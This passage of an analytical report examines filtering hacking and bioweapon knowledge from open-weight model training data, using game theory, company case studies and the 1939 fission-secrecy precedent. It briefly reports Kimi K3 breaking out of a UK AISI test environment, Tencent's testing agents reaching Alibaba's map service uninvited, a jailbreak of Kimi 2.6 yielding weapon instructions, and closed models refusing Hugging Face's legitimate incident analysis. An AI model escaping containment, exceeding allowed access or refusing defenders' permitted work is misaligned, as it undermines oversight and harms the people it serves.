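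Parfit also limited the set to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose developer C publishes an unfiltered model that scores 50. Attackers already have a model that scores 60, whatever A and B do, so C is not part of the group. Among developers that decline to filter, Parfit's principle therefore applies only to those whose models would make attackers more capable if the others filtered.

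This is a strong objection to A and B using each other as an excuse while both can still choose. It applies less clearly once B has published its model, because B can't recall it, and A's filter would have drawbacks without protecting anyone from an attacker who picks the best model. A is still one of the two developers who together could have prevented the harm, so on Parfit's principle, releasing an unfiltered model may still be wrong. But Parfit made the duty to contribute to a shared benefit depend partly on whether each person believes that enough others will contribute, and A knows that B has not. One could reasonably hold that A no longer has a duty to filter, or that it still does because B could say the same about A.

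Another of Parfit's examples favours the developer. Four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person is ready to take the place of any of them. One of the four could leave and single-handedly save ten other people. Someone who credited each rescuer with an equal share of the lives saved might stay, reasoning that 25 lives are more than ten. Parfit thought this a mistake, because the miners survive either way and leaving saves ten more people.

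A developer whose filter would be redundant might do more good by helping software companies repair flaws or by paying for better checks on DNA orders. This justifies leaving out the filter only if the developer puts the saved effort to better use. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so skipping it may not free up much.

#### Forecasts about rivals

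If the rival's model has not been published yet, the excuse rests on a forecast that may be wrong. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will soon publish an unfiltered model scoring 80. If B doesn't, A's filter keeps the best available score at 60 instead of 80. The expected benefit of filtering is 30% of 20 points, or 6 points, even though B is more likely than not to publish. If B does publish, but only after several months, filtering also delays the harm.

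Developer A may leave its model unfiltered because it expects developer B to do the same, while B makes the same forecast about A. Both forecasts then come true, but the developers themselves created the situation they cite when they say "someone else will", and either could have been wrong about the other.

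## Why would a developer filter alone, and what does it cost?

A developer needs an excuse for not filtering only if filtering has drawbacks for it. The computing cost is small. The larger drawbacks are lost knowledge, lost customers and a model that is less helpful to people who defend computer systems. But a developer that filters may have less trouble with regulators and better protection against scandal, and these private benefits may make filtering worthwhile whatever its rivals do.

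### The direct costs

Running a filter takes little compute because small models do it well. The small classifier that Chen and colleagues chose scored 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96.

Measuring the filter's effect costs more because it requires training a matching unfiltered model for comparison. A company that did this for its largest model would pay for two training runs and release only one model. Chen and colleagues also drew their filtered data from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number of documents. A developer that has already used all its good text would have to repeat some documents or train on fewer.

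False positives, harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake, are hard to avoid because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. It removes 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless. False positives also tend to come from neighbouring subjects, such as virology and medicine, where losing them does the most damage.

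Even so, filtering did little damage to general knowledge in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, although Chen's mathematics results were noisy. When Chen's team filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology knowledge suffered first. O'Brien has said that his team avoided most of the loss of harmless biology knowledge by replacing the removed documents with extra copies of general biology text.

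These results are less reassuring for specialists, because the science tests are multiple-choice exams. A model could pass them and still be unable to answer a virologist's question about one particular strain. No published study appears to measure how much less useful a large commercial model becomes to doctors or laboratory scientists when it is filtered.

#### Users who leave

Users of open-weight models can easily switch to a rival, but few seem to have left Moonshot AI over its filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro so far. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding projects, compared with 55.95% for Kimi K3. According to IT之家, K3 came thirteenth on Agent Arena for how reliably it ran commands on a computer, and K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models. So the new model improved on the old one in ordinary technical skill despite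 the filter, though an unfiltered version might have improved more.

Security companies have more reason to leave Moonshot. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, its model scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's latest model without the filter and 4.7 points below it with the filter. A customer who cared only about finding and exploiting flaws, and could download the DeepSeek model, would choose it. Moonshot has not reported how many customers it lost or expected to lose this way.

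### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

The *Deep Ignorance* filter searched for rare technical terms, a method that suits weapons biology fairly well. A paper on making a virus more transmissible uses words that seldom appear in a textbook chapter on cell division, and a model can learn cell division without that paper.

Ordinary programming text is full of security knowledge. For example, a program might reserve space for 64 characters and copy in whatever a user types without checking the length. An attacker can type more than that and overwrite part of the computer's memory, sometimes with their own instructions. A programmer can fix this by adding one line that checks the length and a note explaining why. A model can learn to write safe code from the fix, but an attacker can also learn from it how to exploit copies that haven't been updated. Public code collections contain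 huge numbers of such fixes. Removing them all would make the model worse at debugging, but keeping them would leave in much of what an attacker needs.

Moonshot's experience fits this. Maier reports that the company found its model got steadily better at exploiting vulnerabilities as late-stage training increased. Moonshot's demanding internal test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing. After Moonshot removed the security material, the model still solved 81% of the tasks. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, also found the remaining ability striking, and in *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts K3.1 Pro only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark.

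Because K3 already had some of this ability, these figures don't measure how well filtering from the start would work. Dangerous biology can't be cleanly separated from useful biology either, since vaccine and weapons research both study how viruses infect people. But a developer can probably remove a good deal of weapons biology before most of its users notice, and much less hacking knowledge.

### Classifiers around a hosted model

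Some people at closed-model companies think filtering is the wrong tool even for biology. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse explained why the company did not rely on it against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. Removing enough to make a model truly unhelpful for building them would probably have meant cutting a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the model much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with search engines and other tools.

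Anthropic prefers classifiers, which are separate models that read the user's requests and the main model's replies and block dangerous exchanges. If somebody finds a way around a classifier, the company can update it without retraining the main model. It can also exempt customers it has checked. Filtering the training data affects every user, including vaccine researchers, and the developer can't adjust the filter after training.

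For a hosted model, this seems a good argument, but Anthropic has not published the experiments behind it, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the filtering was. It also contrasts with the favourable results Chen and colleagues published earlier. The two are compatible if a filter can lower a quiz score by a few points and still leave a model able to help with a weapon.

The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their users can leave the classifier out. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the usual safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for such models. If a developer has decided to publish its weights, its realistic alternatives to filtering are to change the weights in other ways, which have so far proved easier to undo, or to withhold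 the model.

A developer can combine the two approaches. O'Brien has suggested training a general model on filtered data, then training a copy on the removed material and offering that copy only to registered users such as biologists. An open-weight developer could publish the first model and keep the second on its own servers, behind classifiers. Scientists would then lose less, but they would still have to use the developer's servers for sensitive work, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of open weights.

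### The case that filtering harms defenders

People who protect computer systems need to understand attacks, so a filter that removes knowledge of hacking may hurt them too. Supporters of open weights gained an example in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attackers' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading closed models through their developers' paid services, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included real attack commands and malicious code. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

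Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the break-in.

The incident is good evidence that a defender may need a capable model under its own control. It is weaker evidence against filtering, because screening software blocked Hugging Face's requests and Hugging Face never tried a filtered open-weight model. Such a model might have been adequate because the evidence was already in the logs, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* performed well enough when the prompt contained the relevant text. An investigator also has to recognise techniques that the logs don't explain, but filtering probably harms a model's ability to understand an attack less than its ability to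 invent one.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack happens.

#### The industry letter

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3's strong results had alarmed Silicon Valley and that the US government was considering action against open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent such restrictions.

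Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition, and let customers keep control of their data. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control a model after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that many independent teams can find more flaws than one company, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

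The letter doesn't mention filtering training data. Two of the signatories, OpenAI and EleutherAI, have filtered open-weight models, so they presumably see no conflict between filtering and open weights. The defenders' argument still counts against filtering out security knowledge, because a defender's filtered model would not be "comparable" to an attacker's unfiltered one. The argument is much weaker for biology, which the letter never discusses.

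#### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

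He disagreed with the letter's claim about defenders. He fears that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim. Many of the signatories have the opposite interest, since they sell chips, cloud services or products built on free models.

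Amodei's argument depends on capabilities that nobody has shown current models to have. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from 2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in completing the main tasks. Amodei writes that testing should settle whether the danger is real, and his caution seems right. But if he is correct about how slow biological defence is, it would be a mistake to wait for clear evidence of harm before filtering models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

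Both sides may be right about the subject they know best. The signatories' case is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use a model's findings immediately, and Amodei's for biology. That would be a reason to filter weapons biology thoroughly and hacking knowledge lightly, if at all. Moonshot appears to have done the reverse, since hacking is the only subject it is known to have filtered.

### What the developer gains

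Moonshot says it filtered K3.1 Pro because it does not want its open weights to advance the state of the art in hacking. This may be sincere, but a company in its position also had commercial reasons to filter.

Regulatory pressure may be one reason to filter. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before Moonshot's announcement, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Axios reported that officials in Washington had considered sanctions on Chinese companies accused of training their models on American ones. A filter may weaken the case for treating Chinese open-weight models as a security threat, though it doesn't address the accusation about training.

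Moonshot also has more to lose than it did a year ago. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and may list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August. If investigators traced a serious attack to Kimi shortly before the listing, the damage could easily exceed what Moonshot would lose in sales to security companies by filtering.

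Avoiding bad publicity is another reason to filter. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, spent a week tricking an earlier model, Kimi 2.6, into ignoring its restrictions. CBS News reported that the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. A filtered model can still discuss these subjects, but the details can be wrong or missing, which leaves less for journalists to report and attackers to use.

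The benefit in court is harder to judge. After an attack, a developer could point to its filter as a reasonable precaution. A victim's lawyer could answer that the filter proves the developer knew of the danger, and ask why the filter removed so little. The developer's argument should usually be stronger, but this depends on the country and the facts of the case.

The effect of filtering on customers probably depends on their work. A bank or a school that wants help with documents gains a little reassurance and loses almost nothing, while a hospital laboratory or a security company may lose some of the knowledge it pays for.

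A developer can also gain much of this goodwill without filtering well, because customers can't inspect the training data. A company that removed a token amount of text and publicized it heavily might get nearly the same praise as one that filtered thoroughly. Developers therefore have a more reliable private incentive to be seen filtering than to do it well.

### A game with five developers

Private benefits may not cover the full cost of filtering, in which case a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In a simple example from game theory, five developers have equally capable models. Filtering costs each of them 2, in units that measure both money and safety. If all five filter, each gains 5 from a safer world. If even one doesn't, attackers use its model and no developer gains anything, as in the weakest-link account of protection.

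The table shows what one developer earns. In the last column, that developer also wins extra sales worth 4 if it is the only one that doesn't filter.

| The other four | It filters | It doesn't filter | It doesn't filter, with extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filter | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 | 4 |
| At least one doesn't | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | 0 |

Without the extra sales, the game has two stable outcomes. If all five filter, each earns 3, and a developer that stopped would fall to 0. If none filters, each earns 0, and a developer that started alone would fall to −2. This is an assurance game, in which each party has reason to cooperate only if it expects the others to. All five developers prefer the outcome where everyone filters, but not filtering is the safe choice because it never earns less than 0.

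A developer should filter if 5 times the chance that all four others filter is greater than 2, so that chance must be above 40%. This condition is demanding because all four other companies have to filter. If each does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is *p*⁴.

| Chance that each rival filters | Chance that all four do | Expected result of filtering |
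|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | −0.8 |
| 80% | 41% | about 0 |
| 90% | 66% | +1.3 |

Filtering is worthwhile only if the developer is about 80% confident that each rival will filter too, or about 90% confident if there are ten developers instead of five.

With the extra sales, a developer earns more by not filtering, whatever the others do. If the other four filter, it earns 4 by not filtering and 3 by filtering. If at least one of them doesn't filter, it earns 0 by not filtering and −2 by filtering. All five therefore choose not to filter and each earns 0, although each would have earned 3 if all had filtered. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone can't solve it because a developer that trusts its rivals to filter still earns more by not filtering.

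Private benefits can turn the game back into an assurance game. If filtering brings a developer 1.5 in goodwill whatever the others do, the developer earns 4.5 when everyone filters, more than the 4 from defecting, but still loses 0.5 if it filters alone. With goodwill above 2, it would filter even if nobody else did.

#### How well the game fits the industry

The assumption that filtering brings no benefit until everyone does it is roughly right for skilled attackers, who can choose the least protected model. It is too strict for people who use whatever model they already have, so filtering alone should bring a little more benefit than it does in the game. The game also leaves out the unfiltered models already in circulation, which limit the benefit to future increases in capability.

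The gain of 5 is probably the most optimistic number, because an attack would harm mainly the public and a developer would bear only a small share of the loss. If each developer gained 1 instead of 5, it would lose 1 by filtering even if every other developer filtered too, however much the public gained. The only stable outcome would then be that nobody filters.

Real developers also differ in what filtering costs them. For biology, the cost may be well below 2, because few paying customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Extra sales from keeping that knowledge should also be small, so biology looks like an assurance game, or even a case where private benefits alone are enough to justify filtering. Hacking knowledge has a large legitimate market, and Z.ai would give up a main selling point of GLM-5.3 by filtering it out. The prisoner's dilemma better describes the choice facing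 Z.ai and any developer competing with it for security customers.

The game also simplifies by treating the rivals' choices as independent. The companies face similar pressures from governments and investors, so if one filters, the others are more likely to. If the four rivals always made the same choice, a developer would need only 40% confidence that they would filter, instead of 80% confidence in each. Developers also release models every few months and can react to each other, whereas the game assumes they all choose once, at the same time. However, they can't easily see what a rival removed.

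OpenAI and Moonshot have both filtered open-weight models without any known promise from their rivals to do the same. In the five-developer game, each would have lost 2. Most likely, private benefits or the companies' own concern about misuse outweighed what they lost by filtering at the strength they chose. A company that filters for its own benefit has reason to stop once filtering further would lose it more in customers than it would gain in goodwill. Moonshot may have reached that point while the model could still solve 81% of its exploit tasks.

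## Does one developer's filtering lead others to follow?

A filter that barely slows an attacker today could still matter if it led other developers to filter their next models. In autumn 2026, three Chinese companies announced within weeks of each other that they had each kept hacking material out of a new model's training. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Tencent followed Moonshot by only eleven days, too little time to copy a filter and retrain a large model.

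### How a precedent could work

A developer may avoid filtering for fear of ruining its model. Until October 2026, the public evidence on this risk came mostly from small research models and from gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published no unfiltered comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro then led an outside ranking of open-weight models despite its filter, which is better evidence that a filtered model can compete.

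Published tools make it easier for other developers to follow. O'Brien and colleagues described their biology filter step by step, so another team could rebuild it without repeating their trial and error. But a list of rare virology terms doesn't help find attack techniques in ordinary code, so a company that wants to filter hacking material has to start almost from scratch. Developers also have a reason to keep their filters private, since an attacker could use a full account of what they removed to work out what to add back.

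One company's precaution can also change what courts, regulators and customers expect of others. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the industry didn't supply radios either, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A regulator could ask an open-weight developer why it left out a precaution that Moonshot managed to take.

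Finally, a developer that filters publicly may reassure rivals that they wouldn't be alone. In the five-developer game from the previous section, without the extra sales, filtering is worthwhile only if the chance that all four rivals filter is above 40%. Suppose a developer gives each rival a 70% chance, independently of the others:

| Rivals already known to filter | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|
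| None | 0.7⁴ = 24% |
| One | 0.7³ = 34% |
| Two | 0.7² = 49% |

This developer would not start filtering after one other developer publicly did so, but it would after a second. If it knew that a rival did not filter, it would certainly not filter either. Z.ai came close to being such a rival when it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

### From viruses to chatbots

The earliest prominent exclusions were in biology models. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model that designs proteins. It trained the downloadable version without viral sequences or sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In February 2025 the non-profit Arc Institute released Evo 2, which it had trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes.

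Evo 2 left out the same group of viruses as the first Evo model, which its developers described in February 2024, four months before ESM3 appeared. The Evo team was therefore continuing its own practice rather than following ESM3's developers. Filtering was also unusually easy for both groups, because genetic databases label sequences by organism and many of their users had no need for human viruses. A shared worry among biologists and the ease of filtering explain these exclusions at least as well as imitation does.

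OpenAI doesn't seem to have copied the biologists' filtering either. For gpt-oss, it reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, which launched a month before ESM3.

If gpt-oss set a precedent, leading Chinese open-weight developers were slow to follow it. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and none of them is reported to have announced a comparable filter until Moonshot did on 24 October 2026, more than 14 months later. Moonshot's filter removed material on hacking, whereas the earlier filters had targeted biology and other weapons science.

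### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, launched the AI model Hy4 on 4 November. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company filtered the training data to remove material on exploit development (writing programs that take advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system, usually with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses).

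Tencent calls what it kept "defensive". According to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, this includes repairing vulnerabilities and generating proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. These skills are hard to separate from the ones Tencent filtered out, because a proof of concept that crashes a program is often the first step towards an exploit that takes control of it. Defenders use reverse engineering to find out what malicious software does, so the filter may hinder them too.

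#### What Tencent tested

Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking fears* that the specialists found no sign of higher risk that the model would help users break into software or bypass security protections. IT之家 identifies the testers as Xuanwu and Keen, two of Tencent's security research laboratories. The laboratories have relevant expertise, but they are part of the company whose model they were judging.

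The finding is also weak evidence about whether the filter worked. Hy4 might have done badly at hacking without one, and a model that adds no risk beyond that of other downloadable models could still be quite good at hacking. Moonshot reported scores with and without its measures, but the news accounts of Hy4 include no such comparison.

Tencent concluded that Hy4 could not meaningfully make harmful biology experiments easier to carry out. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, adds that Hy4 knows a lot about biology but is worse at designing open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models. None of these accounts describes a biology filter, so Tencent seems to be relying on Hy4's weakness at designing experiments, and its next model may be better at this.

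#### What Tencent published

At the launch, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards (documents describing a model's safety testing) "in the coming days". It released them 16 days later, on 20 November. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reports that the system card covers the evaluation methods, the results and the known risks.

Tencent also published the pretrained base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. This helps outsiders check the filter, because they can test what the model knows without wondering whether it is refusing to answer. It may also help attackers, who would have no refusals to remove.

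Tencent had already published the weights of a preview of Hy4 on 28 August. The preview has 770 billion parameters, the same as the final model, and Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes it as an early version with "real headroom left in both pre-training and post-training". The reports on the November filter don't mention a filter in the preview. If Tencent didn't filter the preview and built the final model by training the preview further, the final model probably retains whatever hacking knowledge the preview learned. Either way, attackers can still download the preview.

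### Alibaba and the developers that did not filter

Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max later in November and did not publish the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links the model's upgraded security measures to worries about open-weight models and to the similar moves by Tencent and Moonshot. The closed weights could easily look like part of the same trend.

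But Alibaba had been withholding its best models for more than a year. In *The open-source runway*, Jordamøn (2026) traces the change to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and explains it commercially. Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and customers who can download its best model have less reason to pay for access to it. By April 2026 the company was keeping its most capable models for paying customers and promising open weights only in "developer-friendly sizes", and it has promised much the same for Qwen4.

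The training data is more relevant to whether other developers follow. The Vietnamese article *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that Alibaba kept knowledge useful for finding and repairing flaws but excluded content meant to improve attacks, much as Tencent had done. Alibaba addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with special datasets and further training after the main run, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*. That is closer to refusal training than to filtering, and users could probably undo it in an open-weight model.

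A filter is less necessary for Qwen4-Max than for Hy4, because Alibaba can screen requests on its own servers. Filtering would matter more in the smaller Qwen4 models that people will be able to download. There are no reports of Alibaba saying whether it will filter those the same way.

Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek is reported to have filtered its models. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for security work and published it around the end of August. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before releasing the weights. Such warnings help the owners of vulnerable software but leave the model's abilities intact. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

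Safety reporting has not become normal in China either. The Vietnamese article cites an October finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis that leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%).

### What caused the sequence?

Ding and Anderson say the new models followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI hacking tools. The order of events in 2026 only partly supports this.

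| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | AI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 August | Tencent publishes Hy4 preview |
| Around the end of August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 |
| The week before Moonshot's announcement | China proposes export controls |
| 24 October | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro and its filter |
| 4 November | Tencent announces Hy4 and its filter |
| Later in November | Alibaba announces Qwen4-Max and its exclusions |

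A developer has to filter data before training on it. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it had already trained the filtered model and tested it against a similar version without the measures. With a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, that takes longer than the week or so between the draft's publication and the announcement, so the published draft can't have prompted the filter. Moonshot might have known about the government's plans earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did.

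Tencent, too, probably decided to filter before Moonshot said anything in public. Even if Tencent filtered only the last stage of training, eleven days would have been very little time to choose the data, run the training and have two laboratories audit the result.

Eleven days was enough time, however, for Tencent to write an announcement. It may have planned its filter months earlier and decided to advertise it after seeing how people received Moonshot's. In that case, Moonshot's precedent would have changed what companies disclose before it changed how they train their models. More disclosure would still be progress in an industry that publishes so few safety results, but it would not make the models any less capable of hacking.

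Public alarm over the summer's attacks fits the dates better, since July left enough time to filter late-stage training data. Moonshot also had its own reason to filter. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at UK AISI, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. In October, Tencent was embarrassed when agents it was using to test other companies' models requested information from Alibaba's map service, which they were not meant to do. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models, which include Hy4, were not involved. The incident probably came too late to affect Hy4's training data, but it gave Tencent another reason to publicise a filter.

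Some of the concern seems sincere. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". He used to work at OpenAI, which had filtered models before Tencent did. Ideas can spread unannounced when people change jobs, though nobody has reported that filtering spread this way.

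Regulation may still have played a part. Early in November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers, and large companies often act before a rule takes effect. But the filters don't closely match the export proposal. According to The Indian Express, the proposal would restrict tools that discover vulnerabilities, and Tencent and Alibaba deliberately kept that ability. Companies filtering mainly to satisfy the proposal would have had reason to remove it.

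#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated records of the training data would best show when Tencent began filtering. If it had already filtered Hy4 preview by August, neither Moonshot's announcement nor the published draft could have been the cause. Outsiders can roughly estimate the timing by testing both the preview and the final model. If the final model is better at ordinary programming but worse at writing exploits, Tencent probably introduced the filter after August. If it is better at both, the filter could have come earlier, or it could have come later and had little effect.

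Chinese export rules don't bind American or European companies that train and publish their own models, so if many of those companies started filtering out hacking knowledge, that would point to public alarm or imitation. If only Chinese companies filtered, regulation would look more important. If the Chinese government dropped the proposal and the companies kept filtering, that would suggest they had other reasons to filter.

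If Z.ai filters its next model, that would not show which explanation is right, because Z.ai faces the same government, has read the same news and has watched the same rivals. A decision not to filter would tell us more, since it would mean that these pressures together did not outweigh the value of hacking skill to its customers.

Alarm and expected regulation together seem to explain the filtering better than imitation does, though the dates are too weak as evidence to be certain. Imitation is more plausible as an explanation for the announcements.

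### The objection that it is all publicity

A sceptic could say that the companies are promoting their filters because filters now bring good publicity. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified its comparison, Tencent employees audited Hy4, and "defensive" can be interpreted broadly. Rivals might conclude that a modest filter and a confident statement are enough, in which case they would copy the statements without doing much filtering.

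But a company can have selfish motives and still remove the data. It also risks embarrassment if its public claims prove false, particularly when it publishes weights that anyone can test. Moonshot's figures were not especially flattering, since they showed that most of the hacking ability remained. If companies expect praise for filtering, customers or governments have probably begun to want it, which is one way a precedent is supposed to work.

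This reply is convincing about motives but less so about whether developers can trust each other's filters. In the table of chances above, a rival counted as certain to filter. A developer that sees only a 50% chance that a rival's announced filter is real has less confidence in that rival than the 70% it started with. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Rivals need to know how well each filter works before they can rely on it.

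### When physicists tried to withhold fission research

Scientists faced a similar problem in 1939, shortly after the discovery that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, the neutrons could split further atoms and start a chain reaction, possibly in a bomb. He feared Germany would build one. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and raised the possibility of not publishing such results.

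In March, Joliot's group reported in print that splitting uranium did release neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had reached similar results at Columbia University, and they asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Colleagues sought support in Britain, where leading physicists were willing to cooperate. But in April the Paris group refused, saying the proposal was reasonable but came too late because the American press had already reported related work.

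The Columbia physicists then allowed their papers to be published. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, which was above the true figure of roughly 2.5 and more than enough to suggest that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about uranium. One group's refusal had been enough to end the attempt at secrecy, much as the weakest-link account would predict. The group's excuse resembled that of a developer who points to models already available.

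Physicists did withhold results after war broke out in September 1939. Joliot's group left a paper on chain reactions in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences instead of publishing it. In 1940 Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee, and American journal editors sent it papers on uranium before printing them. Authors agreed to wait, and the journals recorded when each paper had arrived so that scientists wouldn't lose credit for a discovery. Some of the papers weren't published until 1946.

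Szilard's example had not been enough to get physicists to delay publication. The war changed what they thought was at stake, and the committee gave each author some assurance that others were waiting too. Public alarm in 2026 may be changing AI developers' views of the stakes in a similar way, though far less strongly.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The physicists were withholding discoveries that German scientists might not yet have made, whereas a filter usually removes published material that an attacker can still find elsewhere. Delaying a paper did its author little harm once the submission date was on record, but a company can lose customers for as long as its model is filtered. Breit's committee could read the papers it was judging, but AI developers can't read each other's training data. Most of the American and British physicists also wanted the same side to win the war,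 whereas Moonshot, Tencent and OpenAI have no shared aim of that kind, and their governments regard each other as rivals.

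## What would an industry-wide filtering rule require?

An industry-wide filtering rule would have to specify which developers it covers, what they must leave out of their training data, and how to detect violations. No country appears to have such a binding rule. Companies, scientists and governments have proposed several similar measures, which apply at different points, from the laboratory that produces the data to the finished model.

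| Route | Whom it binds | What they leave out | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies that sign | Whatever they promise | The company's own reports, or outside tests of the model |
| Shared filters and public datasets | Nobody | Whatever the makers removed | Anyone can search a public dataset, but not the private text a developer adds |
| Limits on new biological data | Scientists who produce it | The most dangerous data on pathogens | Access logs, hidden identifiers and decoy records |
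| Mandatory testing before release | Developers of capable models, wherever the law applies | Whatever they must remove to pass | A failed test |

### Promises and shared tools

Companies can agree most easily on rules they write themselves. In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones. Developers could publish a "green" model with ordinary precautions, release a "yellow" one only in stages or to approved users, and hold back a "red" one. Tse and colleagues warn against relying on filtering alone, partly because researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. The framework is guidance, and it appeared after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's next model will be a better test of whether the company follows it.

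Industry groups could also adopt a common filter. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes two groups that Nvidia set up in 2026. The Nemotron Coalition, which includes Mistral AI and Thinking Machines, pools data and testing resources to build open models, so a single filter could cover all its shared data. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include Microsoft and Hugging Face, develops security tools. Shivam mentions no filtering commitment by either group and names no members based in China, whose developers make the strongest downloadable models.

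More modestly, developers could promise to disclose what they removed. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computation it spent on filtering, which makes it hard to work out why some filters succeed and others fail. Publishing these figures would reveal little to an attacker. It would make a token filter easier to recognise, though it wouldn't prove that the developer removed the right documents.

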